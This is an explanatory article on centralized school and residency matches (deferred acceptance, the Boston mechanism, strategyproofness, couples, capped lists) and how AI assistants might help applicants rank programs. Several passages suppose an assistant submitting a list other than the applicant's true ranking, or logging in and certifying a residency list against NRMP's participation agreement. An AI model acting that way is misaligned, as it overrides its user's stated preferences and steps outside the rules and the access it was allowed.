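# AI Assistants That Rank Schools and Residency Programs for Applicants in Centralized Matches

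## How does a centralized match turn rankings into places?

A centralized match collects ranked lists from applicants and assigns the applicants to places by a published rule. Many cities use one to fill public school seats, and the United States uses one to place new doctors in hospital training. A program is any school, course or residency post that an applicant can rank. A list, or rank-order list, is the ranking the applicant submits. Applicants can now use an AI assistant, meaning a system that advises on the list, writes it or submits it. How well the assistant does depends partly on the information it has about the applicant and partly on the rule, because a list that gets an applicant a good place under one rule can fail to do so under another.

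Centralized matches replaced less orderly admissions systems. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) describes high school admissions in New York City before a redesign in 2004. Students applied to five of more than 600 programs, and some received several offers. Each student could accept one offer and one waitlist place. The cycle ran twice more, and officials then placed most of the remaining students by hand at schools near their homes. There were too few rounds of offers to settle all the placements, a problem economists call congestion. In medicine, the problem was that hospitals made offers very early or with very short deadlines. Medical students asked for a match to stop this, and the first one ran in 1952.

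### Who ranks whom

In New York today, only families rank. NYC Public Schools' *High School*, a guide for applicants, says the city offers more than 700 programs at over 400 high schools and recommends listing at least twelve programs in true order of preference. The schools never see that order. Each program has a priority, which is the order in which it takes applicants. Law, exam scores, a lottery or the program's own choice can determine a priority, and New York uses several of these. NYC Public Schools' *The Match* explains that a program may sort applicants into priority groups and make offers to everyone in group 1 before anyone in group 2. A random number determines the order within a group, though some programs use grades or auditions instead. The same student can therefore have high priority at one program and low priority at another.

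In the residency match, applicants interview at programs over the winter, and then applicants and programs rank each other. An applicant can match only to a program that also ranked the applicant. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the nonprofit that runs the match, reported in *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) that 48,050 applicants certified rank lists for 44,344 positions. Of those applicants, 79.8 percent matched to a first-year position.

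A school's priorities differ morally from a hospital's preferences. *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) treats public schools as objects that students consume, with priorities set by state or local law, whereas a hospital has its own preferences and an interest in the result. The difference hardly affects how places are assigned, because both kinds of program have an ordered list of applicants and a number of places.

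The residency match has complications that school choice mostly lacks. Two applicants can link their lists as a couple, and 1,258 couples did so in 2026. Some posts begin only after a separate preliminary year, so an applicant may need two places that fit together. The simple theory does not strictly cover such cases, but *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by Roth and Peranson, reports computational experiments in which the theory approximates the real market well and opportunities for strategic manipulation are surprisingly small.

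### Deferred acceptance

In a simple example, three students, Ana, Ben and Cal, apply to three schools, X, Y and Z, with one seat each. Ana and Ben both rank X first, Y second and Z third. Cal ranks Y first, then X, then Z. Every school ranks Ana first, Ben second and Cal third, as would happen if they all used the same exam score.

Under deferred acceptance (DA), every applicant first applies to the top program on their list. Each program provisionally holds the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Each program then compares its new applicants with those it already holds, again keeps the highest-priority ones it has room for, and rejects the rest, who may include applicants it has held for several rounds. The procedure stops when no rejected applicant has a program left to apply to, and the provisional places then become final.

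| Round | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to X, Cal to Y | X holds Ana and rejects Ben; Y holds Cal |
| 2 | Ben to Y | Y holds Ben and rejects Cal |
| 3 | Cal to X | X keeps Ana and rejects Cal |
| 4 | Cal to Z | Z holds Cal |

Ana gets X, Ben gets Y and Cal gets Z. In round 2, Ben took the seat at Y that Cal was already holding, even though Cal had ranked Y first and Ben had ranked it second. Applicants can safely submit their true rankings under this rule because the school compares them by priority alone, so trying X first did not hurt Ben's chances at Y.

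The residency match and New York's high school match both use versions of deferred acceptance (DA). NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes the same process one applicant at a time. Each match is "tentative", and an applicant is "bumped" if the program fills with people it prefers.

The rule dates from a short 1962 paper, *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, later reprinted as Gale and Shapley (2013). Its purpose was to produce a stable assignment, in which no applicant and program would both prefer each other to what they got. In school choice, stability can also be read as fairness, because no student misses out on a preferred school while someone with lower priority gets a place there.

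The proof that DA achieves this is short. Suppose Cal is placed at Z but prefers Y. Cal applies in order of preference, so Cal must have applied to Y before Z, and Y must have rejected Cal for someone with higher priority. After that, Y replaces the applicants it holds only with applicants of still higher priority. Everyone who ends up at Y therefore has higher priority than Cal, so Y would not give up any of them for Cal. The same argument applies to any applicant and any program.

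There can be several stable assignments, and Gale and Shapley also proved that when applicants propose, DA gives every applicant a result at least as good as in any other stable assignment. A program is possible for an applicant if some stable assignment places the applicant there. Suppose no applicant has yet been rejected by a program that is possible for them, and a full program now rejects an applicant in favor of others it ranks higher. Each of those others prefers this program to any other that is possible for them. If a stable assignment gave the rejected applicant a seat there, one of the others would have to go somewhere they like less. That person and the program would then prefer each other to what they got, so the assignment would not be stable. The program was therefore never possible for the rejected applicant, and the same reasoning applies to every later rejection. If programs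 made the offers instead, DA would select the stable assignment that is best for the programs.

### Immediate acceptance

Boston, Seattle, Minneapolis and other districts once used a very similar-looking rule called immediate acceptance, or the Boston mechanism. In round 1, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and admits them in priority order until its seats run out. Those admissions are final. In round 2, each school with seats left considers the unplaced students who ranked it second, and so on down the lists.

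With the same three lists, Ana takes X and Cal takes Y in round 1, and both places are final. Ben, rejected by X, applies to Y in round 2, finds it full, and ends up at Z.

This outcome is not stable, since Ben prefers Y to Z and has priority over Cal at Y. Ben lost the place at Y by listing X first. If Ben had listed Y first, Y would have admitted Ben ahead of Cal in round 1. A rule is strategyproof if no applicant can ever get a better place by submitting anything but their true ranking, so Ben's case shows that immediate acceptance is not strategyproof. DA with applicants proposing is strategyproof, at least in the simple setting without couples or limits on the length of a list.

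### Pareto efficiency and two more rules

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no change could help one applicant without hurting another. School choice theory judges this by students' preferences, not schools' priorities. Both outcomes for Ana, Ben and Cal are efficient, because any improvement for one of them would take a seat from someone who prefers to keep it. However, DA does not always produce an efficient assignment.

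Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give an example with students 1, 2 and 3 and three one-seat schools, here called A, B and C. Student 1 ranks the schools B, A, C, while students 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. Schools B and C give priority to student 2, then 1, then 3. Under deferred acceptance, student 3 displaces student 2 from A, student 2 displaces student 1 from B, and student 1 displaces student 3 from A. Student 3 gains nothing from applying to A and ends up at C. Students 1 and 2 each get their second choice, which is the other's first choice, so both would prefer to swap. A district that insists on stability cannot allow the swap, because it would give student 2 a seat at A that student 3 wants and has higher priority for.

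Serial dictatorship puts all applicants in one order, often by lottery. The first applicant takes their favorite place, the second takes their favorite of those that remain, and so on. Colleges allocate dormitory rooms this way. The rule is strategyproof and Pareto efficient, but it cannot account for sibling or neighborhood priorities that differ from school to school. With the order Ana, Ben, Cal, it assigns them X, Y and Z, the same result as DA.

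Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to their favorite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Following the arrows always leads to a cycle. Every student in a cycle gets the school they point to and leaves, and the rest point again. In the example with students 1, 2 and 3, A points to student 1, who points to B, which points to student 2, who points to A, so students 1 and 2 get their first choices in the first round. This rule is also strategyproof and Pareto efficient, but it can leave students like student 3 with a legitimate complaint. When all schools share one priority order, as they do for Ana, Ben and Cal, it reduces to serial dictatorship. Che and colleagues report that school systems adopting centralized matches have all chosen DA except New Orleans, which used top trading cycles for a year before switching.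 They suspect that officials found it hard to explain and that parents disliked seeing their priorities overridden.

### Four jobs for an assistant

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) describes language models as delegated decision-makers that act for a person the way a lawyer or broker does. In a match, delegation could mean asking an assistant to explain the rules, turn a description of the applicant's tastes into a ranking, choose which list to submit, or submit it. An assistant that does one of these jobs well may not do the others well.

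An assistant explaining the rules may accurately describe a different match from the one the applicant is entering. Parents in Boston used to advise each other to rank an undersubscribed school they liked first, which was sensible under immediate acceptance. An assistant that passes on the same tip to a family in New York gives them a reason to hide their real first choice when they have nothing to gain by it.

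The rules can also change within a single season. Residency posts that stay empty after the match go through the Supplemental Offer and Acceptance Program, which in 2027 will run in the third week of March. *Introduction to the 2027 Main Residency Match* (Calli and Gaabucayan, 2026) tells applicants that this is not another match. Programs make offers over four rounds, and accepting one is binding, so applicants will misjudge the process if they still think of places as provisional and replaceable by a better offer. Couples also need a separate explanation, because if no pair on their joint list works out, the algorithm does not then try to place each partner alone.

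Turning tastes into a ranking is harder, since the applicant may never have put them into words. Suppose Ben's true ranking is X, Y, Z, but he tells an assistant about X at length, mentions Y and Z in passing, and gets back the list X, Z, Y. Under DA, X rejects Ben in favor of Ana, Ben applies to Z, which has a free seat, and Cal keeps Y. Ben gets his third choice when his true ranking would have got him his second, even though no one tried to game the match. Strategyproofness protects applicants only if they submit their true rankings, so it doesn't help when an assistant has misunderstood them. The people running the match couldn't catch the mistake either, because X, Z, Y looks like any other list.

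An assistant that knows the applicant's true ranking may still submit a different one. Any such list is a misreport, whatever the reason. Suppose Ben's assistant concludes that Ana will probably take X and moves Y to the top of his list. Under immediate acceptance, this gets Ben Y instead of Z. Under DA, he gets Y either way. But if Ana turns out to want Z most, Ben misses out on X, which his true list would have given him.

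NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* describes a tool that shows each applicant whether their chance of an offer is low, medium or high at most programs. Economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs built the estimates by rerunning the previous year's match 1,000 times with small variations. Low means about a 1 percent chance, medium about half, and high about 99 percent. The city wants families to use these figures to decide which programs to add, so that the list includes some likely offers, but still tells them to rank programs by true preference. An assistant instructed to "maximize the chance of a good offer" could easily use the figures to reorder the list or drop the long shots. Putting a program with a 1 percent chance at the top of a DA list does the applicant no harm, unless it takes up a space needed for another program.

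Clerical errors in submitting a rank list can affect the result. In the residency match, every program has a code of nine to eleven characters, and one hospital may run several tracks in the same specialty. The eighth character gives the type of post. C means a categorical position, which lasts three to seven years and leads to board certification, and P means a preliminary one, which lasts a single year. An applicant who confuses the two will rank the wrong job. An applicant who ranks an advanced post, which starts only after a preliminary year, also needs a supplemental list of preliminary programs. Calli and Gaabucayan (2026) warn in *Ranking in the Main Residency Match* that an applicant who reopens a certified list to edit it must certify the new version. An assistant that edits a certified list without certifying it again could leave the applicant with no valid list.

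How much of this job an applicant may delegate depends on the match. In New York a family can apply online or through a school counselor, so counselors already submit some of the lists. The residency match is stricter. Under NRMP's *Match Participation Agreement for Applicants* (2025), which governed the 2026 match, applicants must enter and certify their own lists and must not give their login details to "another individual". It is unclear from the wording whether software counts as an individual. Applicants may show their lists to advisors at their medical school, but the agreement bars anyone from feeding data that NRMP provides into AI tools without NRMP's written consent. The agreement seems to permit an assistant that drafts a list from the applicant's own notes, but it very likely prohibits one that logs in and certifies the list.

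After the deadline, NRMP will not add, delete or move an entry on anyone's list. If an applicant matches because of a mistaken entry, the match is still binding unless NRMP grants a waiver.

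## When is the true ranking the best one to submit?

Strategyproofness is a guarantee to each applicant separately. Let T be an applicant's true ranking, M any other list the applicant could submit, and L the lists that everyone else submits. Write f(T, L) for the place that the rule f gives the applicant who submits T when the others submit L. In the definition that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, use, f is strategyproof if for every applicant and every possible T, M and L,

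f(T, L) is at least as good as f(M, L), judged by T.

The condition covers every L, so the applicant does not have to predict the other lists or assume that the other applicants are honest. Even an excellent forecast of the competition would not help an assistant find a list that gets the applicant a better match than the true ranking does. However, "at least as good" allows ties, so a misreport can sometimes be harmless.

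### The menu

An applicant's menu is the set of places they could get by submitting different lists, with the priorities and everyone else's lists held fixed. Gonczarowski and colleagues build on a 1979 theorem by Hammond, which holds that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives applicants their favorite place on their menu. This is true because every list brings a place from the same menu, so if the true ranking always brings the favorite, no other list can do better. If the true ranking ever brought something less, the applicant could do better by submitting the list that brings the favorite.

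In the example of Ana, Ben and Cal, Ben's menu consists of Y and Z. If he lists only X, he loses it to Ana. If he lists only Y, he displaces Cal, and if he lists only Z, he gets its free seat. With his full list, deferred acceptance (DA) gives him Y, which he ranks above Z. He cannot add X to his menu by reordering his list, because the menu depends only on the priorities and the other applicants' lists. Ana's menu contains all three schools, and Cal's contains only Z.

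Gonczarowski and colleagues also found a quicker way to work out a menu under DA. Their method leaves the applicant out and runs the version of DA in which programs make the offers. The menu is every program that ends up with an empty seat or with someone it ranks below the missing applicant. Without Ben, all three schools make an offer to Ana, who keeps X's. Y and Z then make offers to Cal, who keeps Y's. The menu is again Y and Z, because Y ranks Cal below Ben and Z is empty. X is not on the menu because it ranks Ana above Ben.

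Letting applicants propose in this calculation can give the wrong answer. Suppose two one-seat programs each hold someone they rank below a newcomer. The newcomer applies to one program and displaces its applicant, who then displaces the applicant at the other program. That second displaced applicant applies to the first program and displaces the newcomer. Neither program is on the newcomer's menu, though both looked open. An assistant that only compares an applicant with the people a program admitted last year could make the same error.

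### Why deferred acceptance is strategyproof

Gonczarowski and colleagues credit the result for DA to Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, and to a 1981 paper by Dubins and Freedman. One proof starts from the fact that every stable assignment places the same applicants. Each applicant does at least as well under DA as under any other stable assignment, so DA places everyone whom the other assignment places. DA also cannot fill more seats at any program, or that program would have a spare seat in the other assignment. Someone whom DA sends there would prefer that seat to their outcome in the other assignment, making that assignment unstable. The two assignments therefore place the same number of people, and so the same people.

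Suppose some misreport gets Ben a program W that he prefers to his result under his true list. The assignment it produces would also be stable if Ben listed only W, since he has W and nothing changes for anyone else. Running DA with Ben's true list cut off just below W produces a second assignment. The run goes exactly as it did with the full list until W and every program Ben ranks above it have rejected him, and then he drops out. This assignment is also stable when Ben lists only W, because W is full of applicants it ranks above him. The first assignment places Ben and the second does not, which is impossible because all stable assignments for the same lists place the same applicants. So no misreport can beat the true list.

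### What needless caution costs

Suppose Ana's assistant worries that X is popular and moves Y to the top of Ana's list. Ana and Cal apply to Y, which keeps Ana, while Ben applies to X. Cal then applies to X, which keeps Ben, so Cal ends up at Z. Ana gets Y but would have gotten X with the original list. Moving Y to the top could not have helped Ana, whatever lists the others submitted.

Some departures from the true ranking do no harm. Ben could leave X off his list and still get Y. Fack, Grenet and He (2015), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skip the impossible" and expect it where applicants know their exam scores and can see that a program is out of reach. Skipping a program is harmless only if the applicant is right that it is out of reach. Where a lottery breaks ties or the scores are not yet known, the chance of admission is rarely zero.

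The menu also seems to be the better thing to explain to applicants. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) gave 542 people one of five descriptions of the same matching procedure and tested whether they understood that it was strategyproof. People who learned how DA runs, round by round, scored 56 percent on average, although about three quarters of them could work out a DA result correctly on the first attempt. Those who learned almost nothing about the procedure scored 54 percent. People given a plain-language version of the textbook definition of strategyproofness scored 62 percent, and those given a short account of the menu, with no details of how to compute it, scored 71 percent. Behavior differed less, with participants ranking truthfully 59 percent of the time after the menu account and 48 percent after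 the near-empty one. An assistant that explains DA to a family round by round may therefore leave them no surer that their true ranking is safe to submit.

### Capped lists

Many matches limit how many programs an applicant may list. Fack and colleagues report limits of five choices in Finland's secondary schools, eight in Paris and ten in Chilean college admissions. Hungary's college match sets no limit but charges about ten euros for each program after the third, which also discourages long lists.

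A cap of two would hurt Cal. Cal's true ranking is Y, X, Z, so the obvious short list is Y, X. Both schools reject Cal, who gets no place even though Z has an empty seat. Cal needed to use one of the two entries on Z. Haeringer and Klijn (2008) show in *Constrained School Choice* that under a cap, typically no list is best whatever the others submit. They also construct a case in which no student could do better by changing only their own list, yet one student misses a preferred school that admitted someone with lower priority.

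Part of the guarantee still holds when lists are capped. The cap makes it a strategic question which programs to include, but once an applicant has chosen them, listing them in true order is never worse than any other order. To prove this, Haeringer and Klijn treat the short list as if it were the applicant's whole true ranking. Strategyproofness then applies to it, so reordering the same programs can't get the applicant into a better one.

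Better information helps applicants choose which programs to list when the number is limited. Suppose Dana may list two programs and values Oak at 10 points, Elm at 9, Ash at 5 and no place at 0. Dana estimates the chance of getting in at 20 percent for Oak, 20 percent for Elm and 90 percent for Ash, and assumes the three chances are independent. Listing Oak and Ash is then worth 5.6 points on average, compared with 5.4 for Elm and Ash and 3.4 for Oak and Elm. Now suppose an assistant with better data knows that Dana's chance at Elm is 60 percent. Elm and Ash are then worth 7.2 points, but Dana would have left Elm out. Real chances are often linked, since programs that use the same exam score tend to reject the same people. This makes a list of programs that are all hard to get into riskier than it would be if the chances were independent, so an assistant also needs to estimate these links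 accurately.

### Programs that rank applicants

When applicants propose in deferred acceptance (DA), no applicant can get a better match by submitting a false ranking, but programs may still gain by misreporting theirs. Roth proved that no procedure can always produce a stable assignment and also make truthful ranking the best choice for everyone on both sides.

An example with two doctors and two hospitals shows why. Eli prefers North to South, and Fay prefers South to North. North prefers Fay, and South prefers Eli. There are two stable assignments. The first gives both doctors their favorite hospital, and the second gives both hospitals their favorite doctor. If the procedure picks the first, North can declare that it will accept only Fay. The second assignment is then the only stable one, so a procedure that always produces a stable assignment must choose it, and North gets Fay instead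 of Eli. If the procedure picks the second, Eli can gain in the same way by listing only North.

Unlike schools with fixed priorities, residency programs submit their own rankings and can misreport them. According to Roth and Peranson, a program with several posts cannot be sure that its true ranking is the best one to submit, whichever side proposes, and it may also gain by withholding posts from the match. A program's assistant could look for such opportunities, but an applicant's assistant could not use them, because truthful ranking is best for the applicant whatever the programs submit.

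In the 1990s, when programs did most of the proposing in the residency match, medical students worried about which side proposes. Eli's trick was possible in theory then. In a simple match where programs propose, any applicant who can gain from misreporting their ranking can do so by ending the list just below the best place they could have in a stable assignment. An applicant who cuts one entry too many goes unmatched, and hardly anyone knows enough to cut in the right place.

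Roth and Peranson designed the applicant-proposing algorithm that the residency match first used in 1998, and they compared it with the old one on the real lists from five earlier years. Between 14 and 21 applicants a year, about 0.1 percent, would have matched differently. The difference was so small because each applicant interviews at only a few programs, so few applicants have more than one possible stable assignment.

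### Couples

DA relies on applicants leaving a program only when it rejects them, but one partner in a couple can leave without being rejected. Suppose Gus and Hana are a couple who will accept posts only if Gus is at East and Hana is at West. Eli, who is single, prefers East to West. East ranks Gus above Eli, and West ranks Eli above Hana.

Eli starts at East. The couple applies, Gus displaces Eli, and Hana takes West. Eli then applies to West and displaces Hana, so Gus has to give up East. East now has an empty post, and Eli would rather be there. But once Eli moves back, West is free and the couple can apply again. Every possible assignment in this market leaves someone with a reason to move, so none is stable.

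An algorithm still has to stop at some assignment. If it stops with the couple in their two posts and Eli without one, Eli would have done better to list only West, because Eli would then get West in a stable assignment. Roth and Peranson cite a general result that, in markets with such links, no algorithm can both find a stable assignment whenever one exists and make submitting the true ranking the best choice for everyone.

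In practice the problem looks tiny. About 4 percent of applicants took part as couples in the years that Roth and Peranson studied, and the algorithms they tried always found a stable assignment. In simple matches, nothing an applicant lists below the place they get can affect the result. Roth and Peranson tested whether this held in real matches by deleting those lower entries and rerunning the matches of 1993, 1994 and 1995. Four of more than 60,000 applicants got a different result. Roth and Peranson concluded that shortening lists was a good stand-in for every kind of manipulation, and that few applicants could gain from it.

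These data are thirty years old, but the share of applicants in couples has not changed much and was roughly 5 percent in 2026. A single applicant's assistant would need to know a great many other people's lists to find one of the rare cases where a false ranking helps, and guessing would risk a good place. Two partners with ten programs each have a hundred possible pairs to rank, and an assistant can at least make sure that they do not overlook any.

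### The curse of acceptance

All of this assumes that applicants know their true ranking. In *School choice with asymmetric information*, Kloosterman and Troyan (2020) study matches in which some families know which schools are good and others do not. The informed families fill the good schools, so the seats left for other families are disproportionately at bad ones. For a less informed family, an offer is therefore evidence that the school is bad. Kloosterman and Troyan call this the curse of acceptance, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the prize's value.

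A sincere list can hurt an applicant when someone with higher priority knows more about the schools. Ivy knows that one of two schools, Park and Hill, is excellent and worth 10 points, and that the other is poor and worth 0, but not which is which. A third school, River, is worth 4 for certain. Each school has one seat. Jon knows which school is excellent and has priority over Ivy at all three. Ivy estimates that Park and Hill are worth 5 points each, so she ranks both above River. Jon takes the excellent school, and Ivy always gets the poor one. She would have got 4 points by ranking River first.

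DA has not changed, and it is still best for Jon to be truthful. But Ivy will get in only if the news is bad, so an average over all the possibilities is the wrong basis for Ivy's ranking. Kloosterman and Troyan point out that no rule could be strategyproof in the usual sense for applicants who do not know their own preferences. They also note that more than 5,000 students in New York appealed their assignments in 2004, including 300 who had received their stated first choice. The curse would produce appeals from students who got their first choice, but so would families moving or changing their minds.

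A well-informed assistant could help most here, and it needs to know about the schools, not the other applicants' lists. If it can tell Ivy that Hill is the poor school, Ivy's true ranking is Park, River, Hill, and submitting that ranking gets Ivy a seat at River. Even an assistant that can't tell whether River or Hill is the poor school could warn Ivy that the leftover seat will be at the poor one.

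A district can protect families without an assistant by giving each student a secure school, one where the student's priority guarantees a seat. If Ivy had a guaranteed seat at Park, ranking it first would give her 5 points on average, because Jon could no longer take it in the years when it is excellent. In one of Kloosterman and Troyan's models, school choice without secure schools leaves every less informed student worse off than having no choice. With secure schools, these students are no worse off, and informed students still benefit from choice.

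### Applicants who mind being rejected

Strategyproofness also assumes that applicants care only about where they end up. *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness* (Meisner, 2021) models applicants who also care how high they ranked that place on their own list. They are pleased to get their stated first choice and a little more disappointed with each rejection.

Ben gets into Y whether he submits his true ranking, X, Y, Z, or the list Y, X, Z. If he minds rejection, he prefers the second list because it spares him a rejection from X. Suppose instead that he is certain of Y and that, if he ranks X first, he has a 10 percent chance of getting in and a 90 percent chance of being rejected. The true ranking is then better only if getting X rather than Y matters to him more than nine times as much as avoiding a rejection.

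Meisner proves that any list can be the best one to submit under some beliefs about the chances of admission, even if the applicant dislikes rejection only slightly. But if every combination of open and closed programs has some chance of occurring, the true ranking is still best when the dislike is small enough. It is also best, however strong the dislike, when no other list would give the applicant a higher chance of matching with one of its top k programs, for any k. Ranking truthfully conflicts with avoiding rejection when the programs an applicant likes most are the hardest to get into, which is common. Loss aversion has similar effects, but the disappointment it describes depends on what the applicant expected rather than on the list itself.

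Ranking Y first would still be a misreport, but it would not be a mistake. An assistant with good data could tell Ben whether his chance at X is zero or one in ten. It would also have to ask Ben how much a rejection matters to him, and it should not assume that he would give up a real chance at X to avoid one.

### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

The designers of some rules deliberately give up part of the guarantee. In the earlier example with schools A, B and C, student 3's application to A kept students 1 and 2 from getting their first choices and did not help student 3.

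Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten proposed in *School Choice with Consent*, removes applications like this one if the student consents. It runs DA and finds cases where a school held a student for a time, rejected someone else while doing so, and later rejected the held student too. It takes the last such case in which the student has agreed to waive their priority at that school, removes the school from the student's list, and runs DA again, repeating until no such case remains. The waiver does not change the student's own assignment. With A off student 3's list, student 1 gets B, student 2 gets A, and student 3 still gets C.

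Che and colleagues give a proof that no strategyproof rule can make some students better off than deferred acceptance (DA) does without making others worse off. Suppose a rule did this, and gave some student a better school than DA would. If the student listed only that school, DA would leave them without a place, because DA is strategyproof and so no change to the list could get them a school they prefer to their DA match. A rule that improves on DA places exactly the same students as DA does, so it would also leave this student without a place. A student who truly wanted only that school could therefore get it by submitting the longer list, which means the rule is not strategyproof.

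This can happen to student 1 if student 1 wants B and would rather have no place than go to A or C. If student 1 lists only B, student 3 keeps A, so student 3's application to A is not wasted and the adjustment does not apply. Student 2 gets B, and student 1 gets no place. If student 1 adds the unwanted schools and submits B, A, C, student 1 pushes student 3 out of A, the adjustment applies, and student 1 gets B.

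An assistant that could predict the other lists could find such additions, which would never help under plain DA. The assistant would also have to predict who has agreed to waive a priority. If student 3 has not agreed, the longer list leaves student 1 with a place at A.

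## Who gains when strategic rankings pay?

Under immediate acceptance, the best list depends on what everyone else submits, so applicants can gain by choosing their lists strategically. When Ben gets Y by listing it first, he takes the seat from Cal, who falls to Z. Ben would have got that seat under deferred acceptance (DA), so his misreport only recovers a seat he would have lost by ranking honestly. In other cases, a strategic applicant gets a seat that DA would have given to someone else.

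### Sincere and sophisticated applicants

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, divide applicants into sincere ones, who submit their true rankings whatever the rule, and sophisticated ones, who know everyone's preferences and priorities and submit the list that works best against the other lists. Pathak and Sönmez look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of lists such that no sophisticated applicant could do better by changing only their own.

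The equilibrium outcomes are the stable assignments of a market with altered priorities. At each school, the top group consists of all sophisticated applicants and the sincere applicants who rank that school first. Sincere applicants who rank it second come next, then those who rank it third, and so on. The school's original priorities matter only within each group. Sincere applicants therefore fall behind every sophisticated applicant at any school except their first choice, even if they live next door or have a sibling there.

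Pathak and Sönmez give an example with one sincere student, here called Max, and two sophisticated ones, Kai and Lea. There are three schools with one seat each.

| Student | True ranking | Place under DA | Place under immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai (sophisticated) | Mill, Lake, Ford | Lake | Lake |
| Lea (sophisticated) | Mill, Ford, Lake | Ford | Mill |
| Max (sincere) | Lake, Mill, Ford | Mill | Ford |

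Max has the highest priority at Mill and the lowest at Lake. Under immediate acceptance, Kai lists Lake first and gets it ahead of Max. Lea lists Mill first and gets it in round 1, before Mill considers Max. Lea gets a better school than under deferred acceptance, and Max gets a worse one. Max could have gotten Mill by listing it first.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that sophisticated applicants always do at least as well in the best equilibrium of immediate acceptance as under DA. Some sincere applicants also do better than under DA, as Cal does when Ben is honest, but at the expense of other sincere applicants. A sincere applicant who becomes sophisticated never does worse as a result, but the change can hurt applicants who were already sophisticated and never helps them. There can be several equilibria, and the comparison with DA covers only the best one. In Pathak and Sönmez's simulations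 with Boston data, however, fewer than one student on average got a different school depending on the equilibrium.

This may explain a dispute in Boston. The West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, met regularly to discuss how to rank schools. When the city proposed replacing immediate acceptance with DA, the group's leader told a public hearing, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources". If every family had been sophisticated, every family would have done at least as well under DA, so the group stood to lose from the change only if some other families were sincere.

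### Lotteries and strength of preference

In the model, every school ranks applicants in a strict order that the applicants know in advance. Many districts instead have a few broad priority groups and break ties by lottery. Applicants then choose which list to submit without knowing their place in each school's order, and immediate acceptance lets them show how strongly they want a school.

Che and colleagues illustrate this argument from a 2011 paper by Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda. Suppose Nora, Omar and Pia all rank three one-seat schools in the order Pine, Fir, Yew, and no student has priority at any school. Nora and Omar value the schools at 4, 1 and 0 points, while Pia values them at 3, 2 and 0. Under DA, each student has a one in three chance of each school, worth 5/3 points on average to each of them. Under immediate acceptance, Pia does better by listing Fir first, which guarantees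 her a seat there, worth 2 points. Nora and Omar then each have an even chance of Pine or Yew, also worth 2 points on average. Pia's misreport benefits all three students, including the two who rank sincerely.

The general result covers any number of schools, provided all applicants rank them in the same order and no one has priority. Suppose everyone follows the same strategy, which tells them what to list given how much they value each school. Any applicant could then copy the others' lists at random, using each list as often as the others do. This would give the applicant an average share of the chances at every school, which is exactly what DA gives everyone. The applicant's own list must be at least as good as this option, so no one does worse than under DA.

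This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Che and colleagues note that some applicants can lose once schools have priorities, and that no one knows how far the result extends when applicants rank schools differently. Options outside the match can also undo the benefit. Suppose Pia has a private school place worth 1.6 points. Submitting her true ranking gives her equal chances of Pine, Fir and the private school, for an average of 2.2 points. She now prefers that gamble to a certain 2 points at Fir, so Nora and Omar return to an average of 5/3 points each. A seat at the most popular school may therefore go to someone with a good fallback, even though others want it more.

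Lotteries also make it an advantage to be known as sincere. Suppose Quin and Rosa both value Bay, a school with one seat, at 10 points, and each has a different fallback school worth 6. Each is sure of a seat at the fallback if they list it first, but has no chance otherwise because it fills up in round 1. If both list Bay first, each has a 50 percent chance of getting in, for an average of 5 points. If Rosa knows that Quin always ranks truthfully, she does better to list her fallback first and take the 6 points, so Quin is certain to get Bay. If both are sophisticated and neither can predict the other, then in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each lists Bay first 80 percent of the time and averages only 6 points.

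*Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) proves that this effect persists in large markets with randomly drawn preferences. Substantial shares of applicants would be better off sincere, and substantial shares sophisticated. Many applicants of both types do better under immediate acceptance than under DA, and many do worse. Quin benefits only because Rosa knows how Quin will rank. Babaioff and colleagues therefore apply the result mainly to groups that others can recognize, such as families from a particular neighborhood, and accept that any single member would still gain by secretly switching to a strategic list.

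In theory, then, strategic families gain when priorities are strict. With lotteries, almost any pattern of winners and losers is possible, so who gains in a real city depends on how families there behave.

### Lists in Boston before the reform

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) examined the lists of up to five schools that families submitted for the 2001–02 school year. The city's guide suggested that parents "consider choosing less popular schools" to improve their chances of getting their first choice.

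Many families seem to have understood the rule. At the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, 151 students ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. At the Quincy, the numbers were 187 and 35. Both schools filled in round 1, so ranking them second was useless. The drop from first to second choices could also mean that people either love a school or don't want it at all, but the drop was larger at schools with more first-choice applicants per seat.

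Other families made mistakes that hurt their chances of admission. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants. Another 536 students ranked it second, which gave them no chance of getting in. At the elementary level, 391 students listed oversubscribed schools as their top two choices and relied on the lottery for the first. Of these, 38 percent got their first choice and 29 percent got none of the schools on their list. Students without a place usually went to the nearest school with space, which tended to have lower test scores than the schools they had listed.

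Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues then tested how much applicants could have gained from better advice. They took 159 elementary applicants who had listed more than one school and got none of them, and removed oversubscribed schools from the top of their lists. Sixty-four percent would then have got a school they had listed, and most needed to remove only their first choice. But the researchers changed one list at a time, and a student who gained a place in a full school would have displaced someone else, so the test does not show that all of these students could have got places together.

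The school committee voted for DA in July 2005. City staff had argued that a strategyproof rule would reduce the harm to parents who strategized badly or not at all.

### Welfare estimates from Cambridge and Barcelona

The Boston data show mistakes, but not which rule gives families places they value more. Answering that requires estimating how much families value each school, and their lists are an unreliable guide when they can gain by misreporting their preferences.

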